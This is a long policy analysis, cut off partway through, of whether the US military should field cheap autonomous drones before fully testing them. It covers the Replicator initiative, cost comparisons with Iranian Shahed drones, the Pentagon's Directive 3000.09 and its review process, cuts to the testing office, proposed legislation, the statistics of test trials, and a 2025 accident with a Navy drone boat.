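# Should the US military field cheap autonomous systems before it can fully test them?

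## Replicator: the case for speed and what was delivered

Replicator is a US Department of Defense initiative to give troops thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and other vehicles within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 and gave China's military build-up as the reason for the hurry. The announcement started a continuing dispute over whether the US military should field cheap autonomous systems before it can fully test them. Supporters of speed think that giving soldiers imperfect drones deters an enemy and teaches the drones' makers something, and that waiting does neither. Critics think that troops should not receive a partly autonomous weapon until somebody has shown that it works and that it fails safely.

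An attritable system is cheap enough that commanders accept a higher risk of losing it in use, a definition close to the wording in a Department of Defense account of a 2024 speech by Hicks. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or kinds of target, that an operator has selected. Replicator's planners used "autonomous" more loosely, for any machine that steers itself, including unarmed scout drones. Assurance means evidence that a system does what it should, and fails safely, in the conditions where troops will use it. Operational testing, with ordinary troops in realistic conditions, supplies much of that evidence, and a check against technical specifications cannot replace it.

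### Hicks's argument

In the launch speech, quoted by the US government's broadcaster VOA, Hicks said China's greatest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) reports that in a second speech nine days later, she set a target of "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, across several domains such as air, sea and land. Such systems could help a smaller defender stop a larger attacker, keep people out of the line of fire, and reach troops quickly without long-term maintenance needs. Hicks promised to ask for no new money in fiscal 2024. She also wanted other programmes to replicate the process, which partly explains the name.

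*Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history that Hicks published in June 2026 with her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman, describes how Replicator sped up the paperwork. Normally one office confirms that troops need a system and passes a memo to the next, and the whole sequence takes one to two years. Replicator's staff put the offices on one secure call and finished in about three months. Hicks denied that this amounted to building equipment before its design was complete. By her account, the time saved was mostly waiting time, and she did not ask for tests to be dropped.

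Hicks and Sherman's favourite precedent is the MRAP, an armoured vehicle that Robert Gates, as defense secretary, rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan to protect troops from roadside bombs. The Pentagon produced, tested and fielded it at the same time, and its passengers suffered about 75 percent fewer casualties than those in Humvees. This is a strong case for overlapping tests with deliveries. But Hicks and Sherman concede that the MRAP involved no emerging technology, so it is weaker evidence for taking the same approach with drones that depend on new software.

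David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, went further than Hicks at an August 2025 panel discussion, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). "Give them a 60% solution, they'll figure it out," he said of troops in the field. On this view, early fielding tests a system better than a test range does, because engineers hear directly from users about what does not work. The argument is persuasive for a scout drone, where a failure means the loss of a machine and a little time, but less persuasive for an armed drone.

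### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, supplied the theory. He uses "precise mass" to mean large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz 2024) first explains why such weapons used to be impossible. An accurate long-range strike needed satellites or aircraft to find the target, a platform to carry the weapon, and a guided munition, all of them expensive, plus highly trained people to make the parts work together. From the late Cold War on, the United States accepted smaller numbers in exchange for quality. The paper compiles data on eight technologies, from submarines to satellites, and finds a strong American lead since at least the late 1980s. Its statistical analysis suggests that the lead discouraged some rivals from competing on the same terms.

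Cheaper manufacturing, commercial satellites, and the spread of guidance know-how and AI have since put basic precision weapons within reach of Iran and the Houthis in Yemen. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that a force can afford to launch thousands of cheap attack drones even if only 10 or 20 percent get past the defenders. They want the Pentagon to keep its expensive weapons as well. Cheap drones would swamp an enemy's defences, and stealthy aircraft or submarines would then destroy the main target.

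Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024. Hicks and Sherman largely credit him and his team with the judgement that thousands of systems in two years was a realistic goal, so he is not a detached observer of Replicator.

### One cost exchange, worked through

Cost exchange compares what an attacker spends on a weapon with what the defender spends to stop it. The United States was the defender when its forces fighting Iran in 2026 sometimes fired missiles worth more than $1 million at the Shahed, a simple one-way attack drone with a motorcycle-type engine (Fortune, 2026). The News International's *Iran’s drones cost a fraction of US weapons shooting them down* cites an estimate of $20,000 to $50,000 per Shahed from Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The same article puts the price of an interceptor for the Patriot,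 the US Army's standard air-defence system, at more than $3 million. Military protocol calls for at least two missiles per drone, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US*.

Suppose Iran launches ten $50,000 Shaheds and Patriot crews fire two $3 million interceptors at each one. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Ratio |
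|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drones at $50,000, two Patriots for each | $500,000 | $60 million | 120 to 1 |
| Each drone really costs $80,000 | $800,000 | $60 million | 75 to 1 |
| Half the drones crash or stray before anyone fires | $500,000 | $30 million | 60 to 1 |
| Jets fire two $30,000 rockets at each drone | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 to 1 |

The $80,000 figure is a British analyst's estimate based on the parts of a captured Shahed, which Phenomenal World (2026) cites to show how rough all these prices are. The rockets are guided APKWS, which cost $20,000 to $30,000 each according to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*, not counting the jets' fuel and maintenance. So the well-known cost ratio depends heavily on which weapon the defender has nearby.

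It also leaves out the value of the drone's target. Six million dollars is a reasonable price for saving a power station. Scarcity is missing too, and it may worry a defender more than price. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 of the modern PAC-3 Patriot interceptors in 2025, enough to engage 310 drones with two interceptors each. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, from another Washington think tank, cites an earlier estimate of about 2,000 Patriots in the US inventory and forecasts that the Army will receive only 172 more in the fiscal year.

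Replicator was meant to put the United States on the cheap side of this exchange, but American drones have not been very cheap. Aditi Kumar was principal deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office for commercial technology that coordinated Replicator. At the Brookings panel, she contrasted a goal of $10,000 to $50,000 for a Shahed-type drone with prices of $150,000 to $200,000. The cost of each hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. If 10 percent hit, each hit costs $500,000 with a $50,000 drone. With a $200,000 drone and the same success rate, it costs $2 million, which Horowitz and Schwartz give as the top price of an American air-launched standoff missile, a far more capable weapon. Advocates of precise mass can therefore accept a low success rate, but they need to know roughly what it is, and they can learn that only from trials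 or combat.

Critics of fast fielding would add that money is the smaller part of the risk. A commander can accept the loss of a cheap drone, but its low price does not protect a soldier or bystander whom a faulty drone hits. Thousands of drones running the same software would also share its flaws. T. S. Allen, the Army officer who directed Replicator's first phase until the summer of 2025, told the Brookings audience that almost all current AI performs very poorly in unpredictable situations outside its training data, and that war is characteristically uncertain. Allen concluded that human judgement will matter more, and did not suggest that fielding should wait. In a crisis, the other side might mistake a malfunction near a foreign warship for an attack and respond before anyone had established the cause. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on unmanned war in general, predicts that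 human passions will make machine wars "easier to start, harder to finish", and no less messy for civilians. Testing would not remove the danger of easier wars, since a reliable drone may tempt a government more than an unreliable one, but it could reduce the other risks, as could rules such as Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon has named only some of the systems it chose for Replicator. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists four confirmed aircraft: Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X, Performance Drone Works' C-100, and AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it). Officials have also confirmed uncrewed boats without saying which. Press reports add Anduril's Dive-LD, an undersea vehicle. Seven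 companies provide software for autonomy and for controlling many machines together.

Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, the Pentagon announced some of them in May 2024, and deliveries began within weeks. The second group, which the Pentagon announced that November, focused more on software. By then more than 30 companies had won awards, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry.

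Hicks put Replicator's funding at about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million request to move existing funds in fiscal year 2023, $200 million that Congress appropriated for 2024, and a $500 million request for 2025. These add up to $1 billion, but the sums for 2023 and 2024 seem to overlap. Hicks and Sherman recount that Senate appropriators, instead of approving the transfer, cancelled the budget lines that the Pentagon had offered up and put the money back through the 2024 spending act. They add that the public total for that year was deliberately lower than the real one. The $1 billion figure is therefore a fair measure of what the Pentagon sought, but what it spent is less clear. In April 2025, Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, put the amount spent at $500 million.

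### Delivered, contracted, usable

The deadline was August 2025. Allen told the Brookings panel that month that by the time he left, early in the summer, his team had delivered "hundreds" of drones to troops and had put thousands more on contract, which were "still rolling off the assembly line". He considered the mission accomplished. The Congressional Research Service, citing the same panel, wrote that the department had fielded only hundreds. Both assessments are based on Allen's account, but they differ because he also counted drones on order.

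That difference may also explain why officials kept describing the initiative as on track, as Hicks did in January 2025. The Belfer Center's September 2025 study *Is Replicator Replicable?* records the DIU as reporting the same. *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reports that when DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon that month for the programme's status, cost and progress, a defense official gave one sentence about a successful transition and declined to say more. Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, write that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough by the deadline. The missing thousands may well have arrived since, but no public count shows it.

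The best public evidence on whether the delivered drones were useful is a story Allen told at Brookings. An Army brigade commander who had taken over a formation with no modern drones received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s through Replicator, and found in exercises that they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour going through what still needed fixing, and Allen called the list "pretty long". The story covers one brigade in exercises and comes from the man who ran the programme. It supports the claim that troops learn quickly from early equipment, but it also shows that the equipment arrived unfinished. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific and was Replicator's main customer, said in December 2025 that his forces were exercising with the systems in secure spaces, but he gave no results.

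### Where the time went

None of the insiders who have spoken publicly blames a test for Replicator's failure to deliver thousands of systems on time. Hicks and Sherman list the testing community among the many offices that could delay a programme, but the delays they describe have other causes.

Production was one obstacle. Kumar recalled at Brookings that AeroVironment was still making Switchblades in single digits when Replicator selected them. In early 2025, high winds and wildfires in Southern California shut down some of the company's manufacturing. Allen pointed to batteries, whose critical minerals are processed almost entirely in China and Malaysia. Kumar thought Replicator's quantities had not strained supply chains the way an order for hundreds of thousands would.

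Budget problems also slowed Replicator, which Hicks and Sherman had designed to run on the regular budget process. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defence appropriation six months late and passed none for 2025, which left the department on the previous year's funding. Secrecy caused some delay too. The DIU turned out to have no authority to classify information, so another office had to write the security guide before the Pentagon could announce anything.

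Software took the most effort. Kumar said the real challenge turned out to be getting different machines to work together under one commander, though in August 2023 everyone had thought first about hardware. Allen's team spent about six months just gathering the department's scattered data into a few places where developers could use it. The DIU tested the combined systems in a series of increasingly difficult trials. Skipping those trials would have released some hardware sooner, but Kumar thought thousands of machines without working software were not much help to a commander. She wanted the military to test with more drones and to lose more of them in the process.

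Range is a separate problem that no change of schedule would have solved. The Congressional Research Service questions whether the chosen systems can fly far enough to be useful in the Pacific, or cope with its weather.

This evidence is limited because most of it comes from people who ran the programme and can discuss only the unclassified part, but it gives little support to the idea that testing held Replicator back. The Belfer Center study likewise attributes the programme's problems to slow acquisition and budget procedures, and to the changes in training and organisation that the services must make before they can use what they receive.

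### Congress and the inspector general

Members of Congress complained about both the money and the secrecy. In July 2023, a month before Replicator's launch, Senate appropriators warned that blanket authority to start programmes outside the normal budget cycle would undermine Congress's constitutional control of spending. After the launch, Representative Mike Gallagher chaired an open hearing and cautioned against taking money from long-range anti-ship missiles to pay for Replicator. Hicks assured him that such trades were never under consideration, and after a classified briefing Gallagher told a reporter that the initiative was moving in the right direction. Other members had trouble finding out what they were funding. The Congressional Research Service warned that the lack of information, classified or not, could raise doubts about whether the department had properly analysed the capabilities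 and costs.

Hicks and Sherman defend the silence by pointing out that Chinese and Russian intelligence services steal weapons designs, and that the DIU gave several dozen briefings to congressional committees, members and staff. They concede that naming the total cost earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. The risk of espionage is a serious reason to hide ranges and deployment plans, but it less clearly justifies withholding a count of deliveries two years later.

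In July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation that could have settled some of these questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, it bears on whether the chosen systems suit their missions, including the doubts about range and weather. The resulting evaluation, issued in September 2025, is entirely classified. Some members of Congress may know what it found, but the public cannot use it to judge whether Replicator's drones work.

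### The successors

In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved Replicator's second phase, which buys defences against small drones, into a new task force. The first phase went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command, and the Wall Street Journal attributed that handover partly to delays. A separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, buys small attack drones in bulk.

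Far more money followed. A July 2025 budget law included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, and Hicks and Sherman estimate from their own reading of its budget lines that it put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of capability Replicator had started. DAWG's budget was $225.9 million before the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Spending at that rate would match Replicator's entire two-year budget in roughly a week. Congress, which will decide on the request, had trouble getting basic facts about the much smaller Replicator programme.

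The Pentagon also plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2027. A standing command might settle who in the department owns and keeps repairing software that several services share, a question Kumar said Replicator had raised and left open.

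## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons rules and its test office

Any armed drone that DAWG buys must comply with Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and Hicks approved the current version in January 2023, seven months before she launched Replicator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target. Commanders and operators can exercise their judgment before launch, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

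### One drone, step by step

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) would apply to a small propeller-driven drone with a camera, a warhead and software that recognises military vehicles. The drone's intended use determines whether it also needs senior review, the extra approval by top officials. Without the warhead, the drone would fall outside the directive, which does not cover unarmed platforms.

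| Intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| An operator picks one tank on a screen, and the drone homes in on it even if the radio link fails | Exempt |
| An operator picks a particular formation of tanks, and the drone chooses among them | Exempt |
| An operator marks out an area, and the drone attacks any tank of a certain model that it finds there | Needed |
| An operator normally picks the target, but can switch the drone to searching an area by itself | Needed |
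| The drone defends a staffed base by intercepting a sudden mass of incoming drones, while an operator watches and can stop it | Exempt |
| The drone carries a jammer instead of a warhead and uses it on enemy equipment | Exempt |

Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to select a particular tank or formation. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad to be a "specific target group", so a drone that searches an area for that type counts as autonomous. The usual shorthand, that the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects a kind of target, is therefore looser than the rule.

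The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can blur in battle. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may now find and attack them one by one. If that counts as choosing new targets, drones that were exempt from senior review as semi-autonomous are operating as autonomous weapons.

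If the military wants the imagined drone to search an area by itself, three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For a smaller programme, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. The officials check that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask the operator if it can't. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must have done a preliminary review, and the developers must have a plan for testing.

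The drone needs approval again before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official among the reviewers. The reviewers now need results from tests under realistic conditions, including likely enemy interference, and proof that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it does something unintended. Operators must have adequate training, and lawyers must have finished their review.

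The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A brigade could therefore fly the drone in an exercise and send its complaints to the manufacturer before officials approve it for operational use. This would allow much of the early learning that David Berger wanted, but not learning in combat.

The testing rules also cover armed drones that are exempt from senior review, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. Each drone needs "rigorous" checks of its hardware and software, followed by developmental and operational testing that looks for unexpected behaviour and vulnerability to cyberattack. After the initial operational test, engineers must show that later changes have not damaged critical safety features. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the drone works against an enemy who adapts, and reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable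 levels". The directive sets no numerical pass mark, so two competent officials could disagree about whether the same results show that a drone is ready.

Updates are likely to cause friction. A drone needs senior review again, both before development and before fielding, if a new version's algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A company that often retrains its software for new targets could face these reviews repeatedly.

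In cases of "urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define, any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. As written, the waiver covers only that review, so the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still apply. But a drone could then reach troops without any top official confirming that the testing was good enough.

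### Whether the review slows fielding

Officials presented the 2023 revision as helpful to developers. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change". He said that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and that the update was meant to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Another official, in the Department of Defense's own account, called it "a clarification, not a major change". Outside experts broadly agreed, telling Breaking Defense that a new flowchart and a working group to advise developers had turned a vague process into one that people could follow, without major new limits.

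Confusion about the rules may have held developers back more than the rules themselves did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, describes an Army colonel in charge of developing counter-drone technology who believed the policy forbade certain uses of autonomy. The policy actually allowed those uses and exempted them from senior review. One colonel is weak evidence of a general problem, but a clearer text would have corrected the colonel's mistake without reducing safety.

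Two of Replicator's systems offer partial evidence of whether its drones need senior review. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact, but a human operator flew the drone for most of its mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If US troops use both systems this way, neither needs senior review, which is consistent with the insiders' accounts of Replicator's delays.

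The directive could still affect what the military buys without officially delaying any programme. A company might leave out the ability to search for targets to avoid two rounds of high-level approval. Its drone would arrive sooner but be less useful where jamming cuts off the operator. No public evidence shows how often companies make that choice.

The Pentagon has not published how many systems it has reviewed, approved or waived. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking how the new review process was going and got no clear answer. In June 2026, its article *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no official statement that it had not.

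A law for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision of the fiscal 2026 defense act, also requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. Neither law requires anyone to inform the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review is a serious obstacle, a formality or a step that few weapons ever reach.

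### The humanitarian case

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some additions to the revised directive, including extra design constraints and review requirements, but objected that the Pentagon had kept the waiver, left key terms ambiguous and made some definitions worse. The ambiguity is partly deliberate. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defends "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of human judgement differs between weapons, places and even functions of one weapon. A ship defending itself against missiles does need a different rule from a drone over a town. But this flexibility means an officer cannot tell from the directive whether a particular arrangement satisfies it.

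Other critics focus on accountability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that international law governs human decisions and does not cover cases where a machine chooses the target. The Pentagon answers that the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must follow the law of war. That works well enough when a commander launches a drone recklessly, but is less satisfactory when the commander takes every reasonable precaution and the software still targets a school bus.

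About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. They cite the risk of malfunction, the problem of accountability, and the legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. The US government opposes a ban and argued in 2018 that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

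Better testing could meet some of these objections. Realistic trials could show how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, whether it stops at the edge of its assigned area, and how jamming affects both. If the drone made fewer mistakes than human operators in the same conditions, the argument from malfunction would be much weaker, and the results would support Washington's claim about accuracy. They would apply only to conditions close to those of the trial.

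Proportionality is harder to test, because it requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of a particular attack, and both change from hour to hour. Testing cannot establish who should be held responsible for a wrongful death, though good records would help investigators. Vague terms and broad waivers need redrafting. Some people object to letting a machine choose whom to kill, even if it works perfectly.

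Supporters of a treaty have pursued it since 2014 through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one opponent can block an agreement. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* that the United States and Russia had weakened the draft rules. The new draft no longer required a human to check the target before a strike. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, governments were due to meet in Geneva the week of 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

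### The rewrite

President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and told the Pentagon to review it every year afterwards, because AI is changing quickly. The memorandum accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

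The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that are reliable, robust and controllable, and it holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and the law. It does not identify which parts of the directive should change, so the Pentagon could comply by clarifying the definitions, as Just Security recommended, or by removing a layer of approval. Other sections order standard test methods within 120 days and a plan for an AI test range. Those could speed up fielding without reducing the test evidence behind it, if Congress funds them.

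Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then restrict US access to their bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded drone into causing an accident.

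On this argument, a military that depends on bases in Japan and the Philippines could lose far more from one misdirected drone than it saved by fielding a thousand of them early. Gallego offered no evidence that an adversary plans such an operation, but he asked in the letter whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility. He also asked five other questions, including whether DAWG has any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June.

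The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline or finished a version without releasing it. By law, it must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so members of Congress may learn of a new version before the public does.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command gives the Pentagon another reason to revise its 2023 directive. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are to discuss the command's proposed buying powers with Congress by 31 December. The directive assigns the design and testing of autonomous weapons to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command buys drones itself, someone will have to decide who tests them.

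### Cuts to the test office

DOT&E is the Pentagon's main independent check on operational testing. Under the directive, it oversees test standards for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and judges whether the systems on its oversight list have met them. It also sits on the working group that supports the senior review.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian workforce. Looking for duplication is defensible, since the services run operational tests themselves and DOT&E oversees them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to do its job.

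DOT&E had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to the GAO, whose figures exclude military staff. The branch for land and expeditionary warfare had the deepest lasting cut, from 19 posts to 5. The number of programmes on the oversight list also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office still went from about three programmes per civilian post before the cut to nearly four in January 2026.

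The staff who follow individual programmes told the GAO that their workload had grown and now included fields they did not know well. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They said the cuts had made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented operational shortfalls. These employees have an interest in the size of their office, and they were warning of a risk rather than identifying specific defective weapons. Their warning is still plausible, because they are the people who would have to notice the defects.

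Cheap drones may be especially likely to escape DOT&E's review, because it approves test plans only for major programmes and others it places under its oversight. A small drone could easily be neither. Staff also worried that the services might use the "middle tier", a fast purchasing route for prototypes and rapid fielding, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 requires testing on every route, but without DOT&E's oversight, the service that wants the drone will largely decide whether its own tests were good enough.

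### The Senate's proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act would put the review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own directive. The committee finished the draft on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's memorandum. The provision closely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

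The committee tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record which targets it selected and why. These requirements address some complaints about vague language and would make accidents easier to investigate. They could be difficult to apply to a drone meant to keep working after it loses its radio link, since the operator could no longer stop it.

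The draft would also create a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be especially useful for cheap drones that share software, because a near miss with one could reveal a fault in the others before anyone is hurt. DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

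The draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and its only categorical ban concerns the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee sent its bill, *S. 4784* (2026), to the full U.S. Senate on 15 June. The House has its own version, H.R. 8800, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page tracks its floor amendments. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final act. The two chambers do not appear to have published an agreed text by early December 2026, so the senior review still depends on a directive that the Pentagon has been ordered to rewrite.

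## Drone boat accidents and drone competitions

Directive 3000.09 requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, and autonomy makes that confidence hard to get. Testers of an ordinary truck can assume that its driver will brake for a pedestrian. If software drives the truck, they have to check that it brakes, including at night, in snow and in a crowd. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly units and enemy actions could combine in billions or trillions of ways.

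### Why autonomy is hard to test

Nobody can test every combination, and sampling does not fully solve the problem. A pollster can learn about a country from a thousand people if they are representative of it. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that sampling fails for complex autonomous machines because nobody knows how often each situation will come up in use. They exempt simple functions such as anti-lock brakes, which react to a few easily understood measurements. By the same reasoning, a drone that follows a target its operator has picked should be easier to test than one that searches for targets itself.

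Software that learns from examples may also learn the wrong thing. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but actually stops for a certain shade of red. The vehicle could pass every test that used a stop sign. An enemy who discovered the fault would exploit it, so a fault that testers see once in 10,000 runs could occur every day in a war.

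Another problem is that frequent updates leave less time for testing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes this in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Older military software changed every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of tests. Shanahan expects AI updates within "hours and days, not months and years", because an enemy will learn to defeat any version that stays the same. He suggests training people in combat units to test updates themselves, since a central test site would be too slow in wartime.

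Groups of machines can also go wrong in ways that single machines do not. Human pilots from different squadrons share training and can talk to each other, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) points out that engineers must program autonomous systems in advance to coordinate, even when different companies make them. Sparrow and colleagues also warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once.

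### How many trials are enough

If each flight is independent of the others, testers need to see 299 flights without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a drone fails in less than 1 percent of its flights. At a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* flights is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which first drops below 5 percent at 299 flights. If one flight fails during testing, the total needed rises to 473. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 flights without a failure.

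Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports a target price of $5,500 for each of the Drone Dominance Program's long-range drones. The costs below use that price and assume that every trial destroys a drone.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost of the drones | Failures among 60,000 drones at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $1.6 million | 600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $16.5 million | 60 |

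Cheap drones have a real advantage here. The same 299 trials with $3 million Patriot interceptors would cost about $900 million.

But the result holds only for the conditions of the trials. Testing by day and by night, with and without jamming, and against moving and stationary targets would take 2,392 trials, or 299 for each of the eight combinations. After a software update, the results might no longer hold for any of them. The last column also assumes that drones fail independently, but a fault in shared software could make many fail together.

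The number of trials needed also depends on the kind of failure. A commander might accept that half the drones miss, and about 100 flights would measure a hit rate near 50 percent to within ten points either way. The same commander would not accept that one drone in a hundred attacks friendly troops. Ruling out a failure that rare takes many more flights, so it is much easier to find out whether a cheap drone is worth buying than whether it is safe.

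Engineers in other fields get around this problem by combining tests with other evidence. The military fields explosives that it estimates have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic accident, although it could not afford enough trials to confirm that rate. Sparrow and colleagues recommend a similar approach for autonomy, combining design analysis, simulation and live trials. Simulation can cover far more situations than a test range, but it can mislead. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved its dogfighting AI from a simulator to a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, according to Josh Wallin, who wrote both CNAS reports on the subject. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they often did so because of the same novel manoeuvres that had impressed the AI's developers. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, from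 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), draws the same lesson from self-driving cars, whose hidden faults emerged only on real roads.

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends changes that would make such evidence easier to collect. Contracts would require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook "hidden AI". Operators would work with developers from the start, which might have exposed the dogfighting problem sooner. The Pentagon would supply shared, validated simulation tools, so that programmes need not build their own, and would turn principles such as fairness into measurable quantities. Wallin also wants the Pentagon to adapt its test safety rules, because a crash with nobody on board puts fewer lives at risk. Most of these changes would make testing both faster and better. Wallin worries about excessive process, and would not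 put an AI tool for personnel records through the same tests as a weapon.

### The accidents off California

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats within weeks of each other. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel made by BlackSea Technologies at Channel Islands Harbor in Southern California. The vessel suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

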